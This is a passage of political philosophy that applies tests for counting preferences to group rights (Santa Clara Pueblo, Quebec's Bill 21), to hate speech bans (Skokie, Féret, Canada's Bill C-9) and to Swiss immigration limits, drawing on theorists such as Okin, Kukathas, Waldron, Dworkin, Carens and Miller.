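The political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought that Kymlicka's distinction would let too many groups qualify for special rights. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), she argued that many cultures control women mainly at home, by deciding how long a girl stays at school, how much housework she does and whom she marries. A group can do this without a formal rule, and so may seem to have no internal restrictions. The Santa Clara rule was unusual because it was written down and a court could read it. Okin also warned that the people who speak for a group are often older men who benefit from this control. She wanted governments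 to consult a group's women, especially the younger ones, before granting it special rights.

### What it costs to leave

Chandran Kukathas asked much less of minority groups. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argued that people should be free to associate on whatever terms they accept, including very illiberal ones, provided they can leave and a wider society will take them in. He didn't think that groups had a right to survive, or that governments should reform them. On this view, an outsider has to ask only whether the group's members are free to leave, and doesn't need to apply any of the five tests to what they want.

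Okin replied in a later article, *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), that the people with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to. A woman who left school early, married young and has never lived among outsiders may have no income and nobody to stay with. Kukathas accepted that people could lose a great deal by leaving, but he held that they could still be free to leave. He is right that not every loss counts against the group. If a man leaves his church and his old friends stop inviting him to dinner, he has lost something, but they were entitled to choose their guests. It is different if he also loses his house. The political theorist Brian Barry drew a similar distinction in *Culture and Equality* (2001), between losses that other people are free to impose and losses that nobody should be able to impose.

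Julia Martinez could have left Santa Clara, but she would have lost her home and her place in the community. The right to leave did not help her children, because they wanted to stay. Kukathas could answer that freedom of association includes the freedom to turn people away, as a chess club may refuse an applicant. But Santa Clara, unlike a chess club, also governs the land where her daughter Audrey had lived since childhood. The argument from exit is much weaker for groups that control land, schooling or work than for voluntary clubs.

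### Quebec's ban on religious symbols

In 2019, Quebec passed a secularism law, known as Bill 21, that bars teachers, police officers, government lawyers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The banned items include Muslim headscarves, Sikh turbans, Jewish skullcaps and Christian crosses (Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols*, 2026). Quebec's government says the law keeps religion and the state separate, and traces this aim to the province's rejection of the Catholic Church's former dominance. Here a secular majority restricts religious people, whereas at Santa Clara a traditional community restricted a member who wanted liberal equality.

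Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects religious freedom and equality, but section 33, the "notwithstanding clause", lets a legislature override these and some other rights for five years at a time. Quebec invoked the clause for its secularism law, Loi 21, before anyone had challenged the law, and renewed the override in 2024. Quebec's Superior Court upheld most of the law in 2021 but exempted English-language school boards and members of the National Assembly. The Court of Appeal removed the school boards' exemption in 2024 (Lewandowski, 2026, *Loi 21 : la Cour suprême donne raison à Québec, sauf pour…*).

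The Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law on 27 November 2026. According to the court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six of the seven judges held that Quebec had validly used the override in section 33 of the Charter. The law firm Torys, in *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), counts all seven, because the seventh, Sheilah Martin, agreed that Quebec had met the formal requirements. The court rejected the English-language school boards' claim by five votes to two. It also rejected, by four to three, an argument based on section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women and which section 33 cannot override. The majority thought that section 28 only guides the interpretation of other rights. The three dissenters would have struck down the ban because it disproportionately affects Muslim women.

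The judges agreed unanimously on one exception. Quebec cannot make elected members of the National Assembly uncover their faces, because no government can override the rights to vote and to sit in a legislature.

The court upheld the ban without finding it compatible with religious freedom. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that the law reflected a legitimate and historical commitment to secularism, but CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) also quotes him as saying that a valid override needs no "pressing and substantial objective". Three judges would have left the ban in force but declared that it unjustifiably infringes freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality. Four thought that courts may issue such declarations, but the court issued none because Martin preferred to strike down the ban altogether. In *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*,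 the lawyer Jesse Hartery (2026) doubts that the ruling settles whether courts may issue them, and a nine-judge panel is due to hear a Saskatchewan case on the question in March 2027.

So in both countries the highest court let a restriction stand because of who was entitled to decide. In Kymlicka's terms, the override is an external protection for Quebec, a mainly French-speaking province in a mainly English-speaking country, and it protects a restriction on some of Quebec's own residents. Lewandowski (2026), in *Loi 21 : tout le monde a gagné… ou presque*, quotes the Quebec politician Éric Duhaime saying that Quebecers alone should decide how they live together. This defence is close to what the American trial judge wrote about the people of Santa Clara.

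Deferring to the Pueblo but not to Quebec needs a justification, and a plausible one is that a tribe of 1,350 people with a long history of outside control is far more vulnerable than a province of millions. This gives outsiders a reason to leave the tribe alone, but it doesn't make the tribe's preference any more liberal than Quebec's.

### Applying the five tests

The content test is hard to apply to both preferences. A Santa Clara man may support the membership rule because new members would reduce his family's share of the tribe's resources, which is a personal reason, or because he wants the tribe to descend through fathers, which is an external one. Audrey Martinez's wish to belong sounds personal, but she can belong only if the other members treat her as one of them. In Quebec, a teacher's wish to wear her own headscarf is clearly personal. A voter with no children at school who wants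 a secular state has an external preference, and so does a secular voter who wants Muslim teachers to be free to wear headscarves. A parent who doesn't want a religious symbol in front of his own child is harder to classify. If his preference counts as personal, parents like him could easily outnumber the affected teachers, because the test excludes the preferences of the teachers' sympathisers.

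Under the rights test, each side can cite a right. Martinez had a right to equal treatment, and the tribe claimed a right to define its own membership. In Quebec, religious freedom conflicts with a claimed right to a neutral state. The Rassemblement pour la laïcité's *Jugement de la Cour suprême sur la Loi 21* (2026), a statement by a group that supports the law, relies on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the state's representatives must be neutral in fact and in appearance. The group also argues that secularism is essential to sex equality because religious precepts often conflict with that equality. The three dissenting judges thought the ban denied Muslim women equality. Ranking sex equality above all other rights would therefore condemn the Santa Clara rule but would not settle the argument over Bill 21.

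The Santa Clara rule fails the reciprocity test, since a woman who regards herself as her brother's equal has no reason to accept that his children belong and hers do not. But the tribe could have passed the test by excluding the children of everyone who married out. Audrey would still have been excluded, and her cousins might have been too. Bill 21 is already general in form, since it bans the symbols of every religion, but like the invented town's limit on early-morning noise, it burdens some people more than others. Most Christians can leave a cross at home without breaking a religious duty, while many Sikh men and Muslim women believe that they must cover their heads. Whether Bill 21 passes the test depends on whether reciprocity concerns the wording of a rule or how much the rule burdens each person.

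Santa Clara fares better under the motive test, because the trial judge found traditional patriarchy and economic concern behind the rule, and neither is the same as hostility to women. In Quebec, people disagree about what the motive was. The political scientist Emmett Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, writes that the law plainly targeted religious minorities, and the premier of Manitoba calls it "legislated discrimination". Supporters point to the province's history with the Catholic Church, which would give them a reason to distrust clerical power in any religion. Both motives probably exist among the voters, and perhaps within some of them, so neither side can establish the majority's motive by describing the voters it knows best.

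The effects test separates the two cases most clearly, and it counts more heavily against the Santa Clara rule than against Bill 21, which may surprise people who defer to tribes and oppose Bill 21. The Santa Clara rule took the vote from the people it excluded, so they could not help to repeal it. Bill 21's opponents can still vote, organise and sit in the legislature, and the override lapses in 2029 unless Quebec renews it. CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) quotes Joe Ortona, chair of the school board that led the challenge, who called the ruling "the end of the legal road" but promised to raise the law at every provincial election. His prospects are uncertain. The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* reports that the Parti Québécois had won power weeks earlier after promising to widen the restrictions.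 The override also takes away the opponents' best argument in court. Bill 21 therefore passes the test only if a real chance of reversal can rest mainly on elections that a small minority may never win.

### Who is imposing on whom

In both disputes, each side can say the other is imposing a way of life. Martinez could say the council forced a patriarchal idea of descent on her children, and the council could say she wanted federal judges to force an outsider's idea of equality on the tribe. A Muslim teacher can say Quebec makes her dress like a secular person to keep her job. The Rassemblement pour la laïcité answers that a teacher in a hijab imposes something on her pupils. It cites parents of Muslim origin who told the courts that such a teacher put moral pressure on their children by presenting a stereotyped picture of a Muslim woman. Some of these descriptions are better than others,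 but choosing between them requires facts about the people involved.

Some of these facts concern people's ability to leave. A teacher can leave public teaching, much as Martinez could leave Santa Clara, and if this excuses the tribe, it may also excuse Quebec. The strength of the excuse depends on what she can do next. If private schools nearby would hire her on similar pay, the ban harms her much less than if she has to leave the province or the profession. The same applies to the Pueblo. If the council had let the Martinez children keep their mother's house, its refusal to admit them would have looked more like a club's decision about its members.

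Consent matters too, but people can easily exaggerate it. Martinez married two years after the council adopted the rule, so she arguably knew the terms. Someone who starts teacher training in Quebec today knows about Bill 21, while a woman who was halfway through her training in 2019 did not know about it when she enrolled. But people can know about a rule without accepting it, and neither woman had a realistic chance to negotiate. Consent would carry more weight if most of the people under the restriction, asked in private, said that they wanted it. For Santa Clara this means asking the women, as Okin proposed, and for Quebec it means asking religious employees as well as the majority.

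Kukathas would tolerate illiberal groups on the assumption that they cannot force people to stay or obey. A congregation that asks its women to cover their hair has less power over them than a government that orders them to uncover it. Quebec's defenders can reply that the province is acting as an employer, and that employers often have dress codes. That reply is fair for police uniforms, but it is weaker for public schools, which religious minorities help fund through their taxes. It also doesn't cover the law's requirement that people uncover their faces to receive some government services, which they cannot get elsewhere. The Santa Clara council was also a government, with power over land and votes, so its defenders cannot rely on the freedom of private associations either.

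Children complicate all of these arguments because they have not consented and cannot leave. Kukathas's position is weakest here. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and a child whose schooling ends at fourteen will find it harder to live outside the community. The best argument for Bill 21 also concerns children, since pupils cannot choose their teachers. That argument depends on whether a teacher's headscarf puts pressure on pupils. The parents' testimony is some evidence that it does, but it comes from witnesses for one side and cannot show how common the effect is. Even if the effect is common, it would justify the ban only for people who teach children, and not, for example, for a government lawyer who wears a turban.

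## Bans on hate speech

Critics can call it illiberal to want hate speech banned, because a ban limits what other people may say. They can also call it illiberal to want hate speech permitted, because its targets would have to live among public claims that they are inferior or dangerous. Courts have reached opposite results. In the 1970s, American judges protected a Nazi march planned for a village where many Holocaust survivors lived. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Belgian politician's conviction for anti-immigrant leaflets.

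### The march in Skokie

Skokie, a village north of Chicago, had about 70,000 residents. About 40,500 were Jewish, and thousands had survived Nazi concentration camps, according to *Case Summary National Socialist Party of America v. Village of Skokie*. Frank Collin led the National Socialist Party of America, a small group that wanted to send black Americans to Africa and thought Jews had too much power. When Chicago officials obstructed his plans to demonstrate there, he told Skokie's police chief that his party would march in the village on 1 May 1977.

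The village obtained an injunction from a local court. The Illinois courts refused to suspend it during the appeal, so a divided U.S. Supreme Court intervened, as the Court's *Smith v. Collin* recounts. An Illinois appeals court then narrowed the injunction to a ban on displaying swastikas, and in 1978 the state's supreme court overturned that ban.

The village had meanwhile passed ordinances that required marchers to buy $350,000 of insurance and banned both military-style uniforms and material that incited racial or religious hatred. Collin challenged them in federal court. *Unprotected Categories*, a textbook chapter, reprints much of the appeals court's opinion in *Collin v. Smith* (1978). Collin proposed that 30 to 50 people in uniforms with swastikas walk single file along the pavement for half an hour, carrying signs such as "White Free Speech". They would make no speeches, and the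 village did not claim that violence would follow.

The court ruled for Collin by two votes to one. The village argued that Nazi doctrine was false and that the march would traumatise survivors. Judge Wilbur Pell accepted that it would seriously disturb many residents, but he saw no difference in principle between their distress and the anger that political speech often provokes. He also held that the government may not suppress an idea because it is false, and he noted that residents who did not want to see the march could avoid the village hall for thirty minutes on a Sunday afternoon. Judge Robert Sprecher, dissenting in part, thought the march might be so offensive, and contribute so little to debate, that the constitution did not protect it. He pointed out that residents with Jewish surnames had received threatening phone calls. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and Collin's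 party never marched in Skokie.

Some history supports Pell's worry about relying on the audience's distress. Before the 1960s, according to *Unprotected Categories*, American officials enforced "fighting words" laws more often against civil rights speakers who angered white audiences than against people who insulted minorities. White residents of a Mississippi town could truthfully have said that a civil rights march would distress them.

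### Leaflets in a Belgian election

Daniel Féret was a member of the Belgian parliament and chairman of the Front National, a far-right party. The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Féret c. Belgique* (2009) describes the leaflets and posters that led to complaints against him between 1999 and 2001. In some, the party called for policies such as sending immigrants home, giving Belgians and other Europeans priority for jobs, and creating separate social security funds for immigrants. In another, it blamed a refugee centre for noise, damage and fights in the street. A poster headed "C'est le couscous clan" showed a veiled woman and a man in a turban, holding a sign stating that the Koran commands the killing of unbelievers. The party also issued it as a leaflet, in which it blamed the "clan" for the attacks of 11 September 2001.

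In 2006, a Brussels appeals court convicted Féret of inciting discrimination, segregation and hatred, although it found no incitement to violence as such. It sentenced him to 250 hours of community work with an organisation that helped foreigners integrate, or ten months in prison if he did not do it. It also barred him from standing for election for ten years.

The European Court upheld the conviction by four votes to three. The majority accepted that political speech needs strong protection and that parties may propose solutions to immigration problems, even shocking ones. But it held that they may not do so by advocating racial discrimination or humiliating people. It thought that insulting, ridiculing or defaming part of the population can amount to incitement to hatred, even without a call for violence or another crime. It considered racist speech more harmful during an election, because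 candidates harden their positions and slogans tend to replace reasoned argument.

Judge András Sajó dissented, joined by two colleagues. He pointed out that the leaflets asked people to support a party, not to boycott immigrants or refuse to serve them. If the party's proposals were unconstitutional, they could not become law. He accused the majority of treating a whole section of the public as simpletons who could not answer an argument, and of assuming a danger that the state should have had to prove. He also warned that people, including judges, tend to regard opinions they dislike as inadmissible, so they need to be most careful when an idea disgusts them.

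The judgment leaves it unclear what Féret's offence was. The majority wrote that the conviction did not rest on the party's political programme, but also reported that the Brussels court had found extracts from the programme discriminatory. If the offence was the couscous poster, another politician could make the same proposals in politer language. If it was the proposal for separate social security funds, the courts punished him for offering voters a policy that some of them wanted.

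The American court protected Collin's march, even though it would have contributed much less to any political decision than Féret's leaflets did. So the two courts must have applied different standards. They disagreed about how much the freedom to speak matters compared with the standing of the people under attack.

### Waldron on assurance

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the best-known defence of these bans in his 2009 Holmes Lectures, *Dignity and Defamation*. He argued that people in a decent society can go to work, shop and bring up their children without wondering whether others accept them as equal members. Usually nobody has to tell them they are accepted, because they can see it in how the place looks and how people behave. Waldron called this assurance a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it and no single person can supply it. A poster that says some citizens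 are criminals or do not belong damages this assurance.

Waldron preferred the older term "group libel" to "hate speech", because such speech attacks people's reputation as members of society in good standing. The word "hate" suggests that the law is trying to control what the speaker feels, whereas Waldron was concerned with the publication's effects. He worried more about printed and posted material than about shouted insults, because such material stays in view. He did not regard hurt feelings as a reason for a ban, as a review of his later book, *The Harm in Hate Speech*, explains. He also did not try to show that bans reduce discrimination or violence.

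This partly answers Judge Pell. A survivor who stays away from the village hall for half an hour still knows that uniformed Nazis marched past it with official permission. But a thirty-minute march does less of the damage Waldron described than a poster that stays up for months. It is also uncertain how much assurance a ban can restore. If people know that only the threat of prosecution keeps the posters off the walls, they may not feel much more welcome than before.

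### Dworkin on legitimacy

Dworkin argued in 2009 that a ban on hate speech "spoils the democratic justification we have for insisting that everyone obey" other laws the same government passes. Suppose a landlord believes some races are inferior, and a new law forbids him to refuse tenants because of their race. The majority can justify making him obey by pointing out that he had a fair chance to argue against the law. That justification is weaker if the state also prosecutes him for publishing his reasons. James Weinstein (2017), in *Viewpoint Discrimination, Hate Speech, and Political Legitimacy*, calls the speech ban "upstream" and the anti-discrimination law "downstream". He argues that the ban can seriously damage the downstream law's legitimacy for the people the ban silences, and in some cases destroy it.

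Waldron replied that legitimacy is a matter of degree. He thought a ban with proper safeguards reduces legitimacy only slightly, and that its benefits outweigh the loss. Under a narrow ban, for example, the landlord could still vote and argue that owners should choose their own tenants. He would lose only the freedom to call the tenants vermin. Waldron also wanted to limit bans to questions that society has settled, such as whether people of all races are equal, and to leave current controversies open.

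In *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, Dworkin agreed that legitimacy comes in degrees but said that one can hardly justify a defect by arguing that it might have been worse. He doubted that questions of race were settled, and thought they had become less settled in several countries. He also argued that a ban on comparing people to rats or cockroaches would miss what politicians actually say, such as that immigrants "should all be sent back where they came from". A ban would have to cover such statements to have the effect its supporters want.

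They also disagreed about what citizens owe one another. Dworkin thought that a government must treat everyone's fate as equally important but may not force individuals to accept or express that view. As an atheist, he was deeply offended when people said that atheists could not be trusted, but he accepted their right to say it. His example may understate the burden of accepting such speech, because contempt for atheists probably harmed an eminent professor much less than contempt for Jews had harmed the survivors in Skokie.

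Waldron has the stronger argument about narrow bans, since a landlord who can state his case in milder words loses little of his say in politics. But Dworkin's point about what politicians actually say applies to Féret, whose leaflets called for sending immigrants home. By Waldron's own standard, a ban might cover the couscous poster but should not cover the proposals on social security, because immigration policy was far from settled in Belgium. Whether a question is settled is also a risky test. In 1955, when every American state treated sex between men as a crime, officials could have called the immorality of homosexuality settled and prosecuted people who denied it.

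### Marcuse's choice of sides

Waldron and Dworkin both wanted a rule that would apply to everyone, but the philosopher Herbert Marcuse openly did not. In "Repressive Tolerance" (1965), he argued that when one side already controls most of the wealth and the media, tolerating all views equally helps that side stay in control. He called for a "liberating tolerance" that would tolerate movements of the left but not those of the right. He would have withdrawn freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promoted racial discrimination or aggressive foreign policies, or that opposed extending public services, social security and medical care. He conceded that only an extreme danger to society could justify this, but thought that such a danger existed and had become permanent.

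A neutral test may still affect one side more than the other. A ban on inciting violence will catch more speakers from whichever side, left or right, does more of the inciting. The ban is neutral because it relies on a feature of the speech that people can check without knowing whom the result will help, and that could also count against the people applying it. Opposition to a new health programme is not such a feature, because it shows only that the speaker disagrees with Marcuse about health care.

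Marcuse's defenders could say that he also relied on a feature of right-wing movements, the harm they do. His rule would then be a version of the effects test, and he would need evidence about each movement. But if the emergency is permanent, he never has to produce any. A right-wing government could use the same reasoning to ban socialist meetings, claiming that universities and broadcasters favour the left and that equal tolerance therefore keeps the left in control. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1970 that tolerance exists to make rational criticism possible, and that Marcuse's proposal would undermine it. People who silence their critics are also less likely to find out when they are wrong about who is dangerous.

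### Canada's religious defence

Canada extended its ban in 2026 with the *Combatting Hate Act*, usually known as Bill C-9, which received royal assent on 18 June and came into force on 18 July. The act makes it a crime to wilfully promote hatred by displaying certain symbols in public, including the swastika, the noose and the symbols of listed terrorist groups. It also repeals a defence for people who, in good faith, express an opinion on a religious subject or based on a religious text.

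The repeal was not in the government's original bill. Western Standard's *Fraser defends religious freedom protections under Bill C-9* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, told senators the bill might have failed without the Bloc Québécois, which wanted the change. The amendment followed a 2023 rally in Montreal at which an imam called for Jews to be killed, in what he presented as a prayer. According to The Catholic Register, the House of Commons passed the bill by 186 votes to 137, with the Conservatives and the left-wing New Democrats against it. *Religious speech protection in Bill C-9 fails to pass Senate* (Amundson, 2026) reports that the Senate passed it by 45 to 13 without restoring the defence.

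Religious groups disagreed about the bill too. Catholic bishops opposed it, while a Hindu organisation welcomed it. Fox News' *Canada hate bill could be ‘weaponized’ against people of faith* reports that Christian and Muslim groups feared the bill would threaten sermons and religious debate, while some Jewish groups saw it as a measure against antisemitism. Opponents often cited the Liberal politician Marc Miller, who had told a parliamentary committee that Leviticus, Deuteronomy and Romans contain passages with "clear hatred" towards homosexuals. The Conservative MP Andrew Lawton answered that governments should not decide which religious beliefs are legitimate.

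Fraser said that nobody can commit a hate crime in good faith. If he is right, the defence never protected anyone who was guilty, and repealing it should make little difference in court. But if a sincere preacher can wilfully promote hatred, the repeal exposes him to prosecution. The Act has safeguards. It defines hatred as an intense and extreme emotion associated with "vilification and detestation", and a statement does not promote hatred merely because it humiliates or offends. This threshold is higher than the one in *Féret*, where the majority thought ridicule could be enough. Prosecutors also need the attorney general's consent. Another clause protects religious and political statements as long as the speaker does not wilfully promote hatred, but it adds little, since such statements were not crimes anyway.

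The old defence was open to a pastor who condemned gay people and to an imam who condemned Jews. Anyone who wants to keep it for only one of them needs to identify a difference other than the religion or the target. A call to kill in the imam's text would not be enough, because Leviticus also prescribes death for sex between men. A better test is whether the speaker was urging his listeners to act on the passage, and it applies equally to both men.

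### Testing both preferences

Suppose 100 people vote on a ban on hate speech. Of the 45 supporters, 15 belong to groups that such speech attacks, and 30 want to protect those groups. Of the 55 opponents, 5 want to publish hate speech themselves, and 50 want other people to be free to publish it. If every preference counts, the ban fails by 45 to 55.

The content test removes the 30 and the 50 because their preferences are about other people, so the ban passes 15 to 5. Dworkin would not have accepted this result, since he wanted to protect speech with a right that no vote could override. As with the call to prayer, the result changes if the 50 say they want to hear every view for themselves, because the ban then fails 15 to 55.

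If only the five would-be publishers are hostile to the groups, the motive test excludes only them, and the ban still fails by 45 to 50. The 50 may include people like the Jewish lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union who defended Collin's party, and who can hardly have done so out of hostility to Jews. Some supporters of a ban may also be hostile, for example if they mainly want to punish a party they hate. Surveys that ask people which offensive speakers they would allow are not enough to determine their motives.

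Whether a ban passes the reciprocity test depends largely on whom it protects. The Belgian law covered race, colour, descent and national or ethnic origin, so a leaflet that described all evangelical Christians as criminals would probably have been legal. Evangelicals could object that they have to respect others who do not have to respect them. Sajó's dissent suggests one answer, which is that racism is unique because it led to slavery and genocide. That is an argument for special protection against racism, but it would not justify adding only the groups that one political side favours. A preference for permitting hate speech has a similar problem, because everyone would have the same freedom but a few groups would bear most of the abuse.

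The effects test gives little reason to object to Skokie's ordinance, which left members of Collin's party free to vote and to campaign in other ways. It gives a strong reason to object to Féret's ten-year ban from office. One of his leaflets claimed that he was the only French-speaking deputy to have voted against the government on legalising undocumented immigrants. If that was true, the ban stopped the only French-speaking deputy who had opposed the policy from standing for election again. Permitting hate speech passes the test unless the speech frightens people out of public life. The phone calls in Skokie might have done that, but a state can punish threats without banning marches. Sajó accepted that some situations call for stronger restrictions, and noted that daily paramilitary violence had accompanied Hitler's propaganda.

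The rights test again depends on which right comes first. If freedom of expression does, the preferences of all 45 supporters are suspect, and the ban fails 0 to 55. If equal standing does, the preferences of all 55 opponents are suspect, and the ban passes 45 to 0. Judge Pell put expression first when he held that the government may not restrict speech because of its message. The majority in *Féret* put equal standing first when it held that the authorities could give priority to fighting racist speech over "irresponsible" expression. If the two courts had exchanged cases, Collin would probably have lost and Féret won.

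Anyone who defines hate speech, whether for a criminal code or for software that labels posts, has to choose between these rankings. The choice matters more for ridicule and for proposals like Féret's than for threats against particular people, which both sides would punish.

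## Limits on immigration

Daniel Féret used leaflets to ask Belgians to elect a party that would send immigrants home. Swiss citizens can vote on immigration directly. If a group collects 100,000 signatures for a constitutional amendment, it goes to a national vote. The amendment passes if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, Switzerland's regions. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, the largest in the country, has used this procedure several times to try to limit immigration.

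### Two Swiss votes

In February 2014, Swiss voters approved the party's initiative "Against mass immigration". It required the government to limit the number of residence permits each year, for asylum seekers as well as workers, and to give Swiss citizens priority for jobs. According to the EDA, Switzerland's foreign ministry, the initiative won by 50.3 per cent to 49.7 and carried most of the cantons. Parliament left out the quotas when it implemented the initiative in 2016, because they would have broken an agreement that lets EU citizens live and work in Switzerland.

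In 2026, the party proposed a stricter limit, titled "No to a Switzerland of ten million". The full text is in the official voting booklet, the Bundeskanzlei's *Erläuterungen des Bundesrates* (2026). The proposal would have capped the permanent population, about 9.1 million at the end of 2025, at ten million until 2050. If the population passed 9.5 million, which government statisticians expect in 2031, the government would have had to act, particularly on asylum and on relatives joining immigrants. From then on, people with only provisional permission to stay could not have obtained a residence permit or citizenship. Above ten million, Switzerland would have had to leave treaties that add to its population. If that did not bring the population down within two years, it would also have had to end free movement with the EU.

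Neither initiative mentioned race or religion. In the booklet, the committee behind the 2026 proposal blamed immigration for high rents, crowded trains, crime, overstretched hospitals and worse schools. But it also wrote that many immigrants came from foreign, Islamic cultures, and that many people felt more and more like strangers in their own country. The government answered that hospitals and care homes needed foreign staff, and that ending free movement would cancel other agreements with the EU. On 14 June 2026, 45.2 per cent of voters supported the cap, and the cantons rejected it by 13 votes to 10.

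gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,305 eligible voters paid for by the government, includes an open question about people's reasons. Among supporters of the cap, 22 per cent gave as their main reason that immigration was too high, and 20 per cent said the country was overpopulated. Overloaded infrastructure came to 11 per cent, and crime and housing costs to 10 per cent each. Another 9 per cent named *Überfremdung*, a long-standing Swiss term for having too many foreigners or too much foreign influence. The published list has no category for wages. They seem to have mattered more in 2014, according to SGB's *Zu den Studien von Gfs und Sotomo zum Resultat der Masseneinwanderungs-Initiative*, a blog post by a trade union federation that campaigns for wage protection. Swissvotes, a University of Bern database, adds that 11 per cent of the 2014 supporters said they had voted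 yes as a protest.

These figures are only rough. The shares in the 2026 list add up to well over 100 per cent, so some answers must have been counted in more than one category, and gfs.bern classed 11 per cent of supporters' main reasons as obviously mistaken or confused. Its results by age also conflict with another survey. gfs.bern found the least support among people under 30, at 33 per cent, and about 50 per cent among those over 60. The Star's *Older voters, cities led rejection of Swiss population cap, data show* (2026) reports a survey in which 48 per cent of people under 35 supported the cap and 60 per cent of those aged 65 or over opposed it. Since pollsters disagree about which age groups favoured the cap, they are unlikely to have measured supporters' motives precisely.

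### Whether outsiders' claims count

The five tests assume that everyone affected belongs to one society. In the invented town, the worshippers at the mosque are neighbours and voters. Most of the people a population cap would keep out are neither, so anyone applying the tests must first decide whether their claims count. For the rights test, one must decide whether foreigners have a right to move; for the reciprocity test, whether they are among the free equals who must be able to accept the terms; and for the effects test, whether people who never had a vote can be among the losers.

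Nationality does not neatly divide insiders from outsiders, because some foreigners have lived in a country for years and some citizens live elsewhere. Nearly 28 per cent of the people living in Switzerland are foreigners, according to Vesti.bg's *Швейцария отхвърли на референдум ограничаването на населението до 10 милиона души* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, and they could not vote on the proposal to cap the population at 10 million. Swiss citizens living abroad could, and Swissinfo reports that more than 70 per cent of those who voted opposed it.

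The political theorist Joseph Carens made the best-known case for giving outsiders' interests full weight. In "Aliens and Citizens" (1987), he compared citizenship of a rich country to a feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their prospects. He also extended John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Carens argued that if they also did not know which country they would be born in, they would make freedom of movement a basic liberty, since any of them might need to emigrate for work, love or religion. In his view, they would let a state restrict immigration only when so many people were arriving that public order was at risk.

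Carens thought that utilitarians should reach a similar conclusion. He wrote that in their calculation "current citizens would enjoy no privileged position" (quoted in Chang 2007, *Cultural Communities in a Global Labor Market*). Some citizens oppose immigration out of prejudice, and Carens preferred to exclude such feelings. But he thought that much more open borders would be best even if every feeling counted.

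He may have been too confident about this. Chang cites a 1996 report that a group of Mexican workers earned an average of $278 a week in the United States and about $31 at home. A worker who crossed the border would gain about $247 a week. If 2,500 residents would each pay 10 cents a week to keep him out, their preferences would cancel his whole gain. The arithmetic is the same as for Williams's prejudiced majority. Even if outsiders count equally, we still have to decide which of the residents' preferences should count against them.

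Arash Abizadeh argued in "Democratic Theory and Border Coercion" (2008) that citizens have no right to settle border policy alone. He started from the democratic belief that a state must justify its coercion to the people it coerces, through institutions that give them a say. Border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners are entitled to the same justification. Abizadeh wanted citizens and foreigners to control borders jointly. He did not conclude that borders must be open, since the two groups might agree on restrictions.

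David Miller replied in 2010 that immigration controls usually prevent people from doing something rather than coerce them. A robber coerces his victim by forcing her to do one particular thing, hand over her wallet, whereas a locked door rules out one option and leaves the others. On this view, a Canadian engineer whom Switzerland turns away has lost one possible destination out of many. The distinction matters much less for a refugee with nowhere safe to go, and Miller accepts that states have special duties to refugees.

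David Miller argues that a people cannot govern itself without some control over who joins it. In *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016), he says that immigration affects a country's population size, its culture and what later majorities will vote for. He also thinks that a welfare state depends on trust among citizens, which rapid immigration may weaken. But he thinks citizens must still take outsiders into account, and that a state owes a reason to anyone it refuses entry.

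Christopher Heath Wellman would give states more freedom to refuse immigrants. In "Immigration and Freedom of Association" (2008), he points out that a woman may turn down a marriage proposal, and a golf club may reject an applicant, without having to show that accepting would do harm. He argues that a legitimate state has a similar right to turn away everyone, even refugees, provided it meets its duties to refugees in another way, such as by helping to make their own country safe.

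The philosopher Sarah Fine has objected that a state, unlike a club, controls a territory. The same difficulty arose for the Santa Clara Pueblo. Wellman's argument also has trouble with citizens who disagree with the majority. A Swiss woman who lives with her foreign husband is exercising her own freedom of association, and so is a Swiss hospital that hires a German doctor. If the majority stops them, it restricts the state's own members as well as foreigners. The 2026 initiative would probably have done this, since it listed family reunification among the first things to restrict.

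Miller's position seems the most useful for judging preferences, because it lets citizens favour one another but still requires them to give outsiders a reason. If Switzerland turns someone away, he could recognise a housing shortage as a reason, even if he thought it a poor one, but he could not be expected to accept being excluded because the Swiss find people like him unpleasant.

### Neighbours whom people don't want

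Chang's article is about the wish to live apart from foreigners. It responds to Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that cultures can stay distinctive only if communities can exclude outsiders. Chang first draws on a model by the economist Charles Tiebout, in which towns offer different combinations of services and people move to the town that suits them best. Chang argues that if a town's culture is one of these services, people who value it will gather there voluntarily. They can then live among people like themselves without a law that denies workers elsewhere better wages.

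This works for people who choose a place for its culture. Someone who moves to Zurich for a well-paid job may not care about its culture, and if enough people do the same, residents who preferred the old culture may be unable to find it anywhere. Chang accepts that residents may want greater or more lasting separation than free choice would produce.

His second reply is that a liberal society should not give it to them. Liberals condemn residential segregation within a country, even when existing residents want it, because it undermines equality of opportunity. Chang argues that immigration restrictions undermine it worldwide in the same way. He concludes that concern about culture can justify only limited restrictions.

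Miller would answer that citizens owe one another equal opportunity because they live under the same government, and that they owe foreigners less. He also doubts that anyone could measure equality of opportunity between societies that value different things. These objections weaken Chang's argument but do not defeat it, because a whites-only suburb also expresses contempt for the people it keeps out. A border policy can express the same contempt, and its targets can recognise it wherever they live.

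The comparison with segregation fits voters who dislike foreigners much better than it fits voters who worry about rents. A suburb might refuse to allow new houses because its roads are full, or it might refuse to let black families move in. Both rules could keep out the same family, but only the second singles them out by race. A suburb can also limit building as a way to keep black families out, so it matters whether the roads really are full and whether the suburb would allow new houses for white families.

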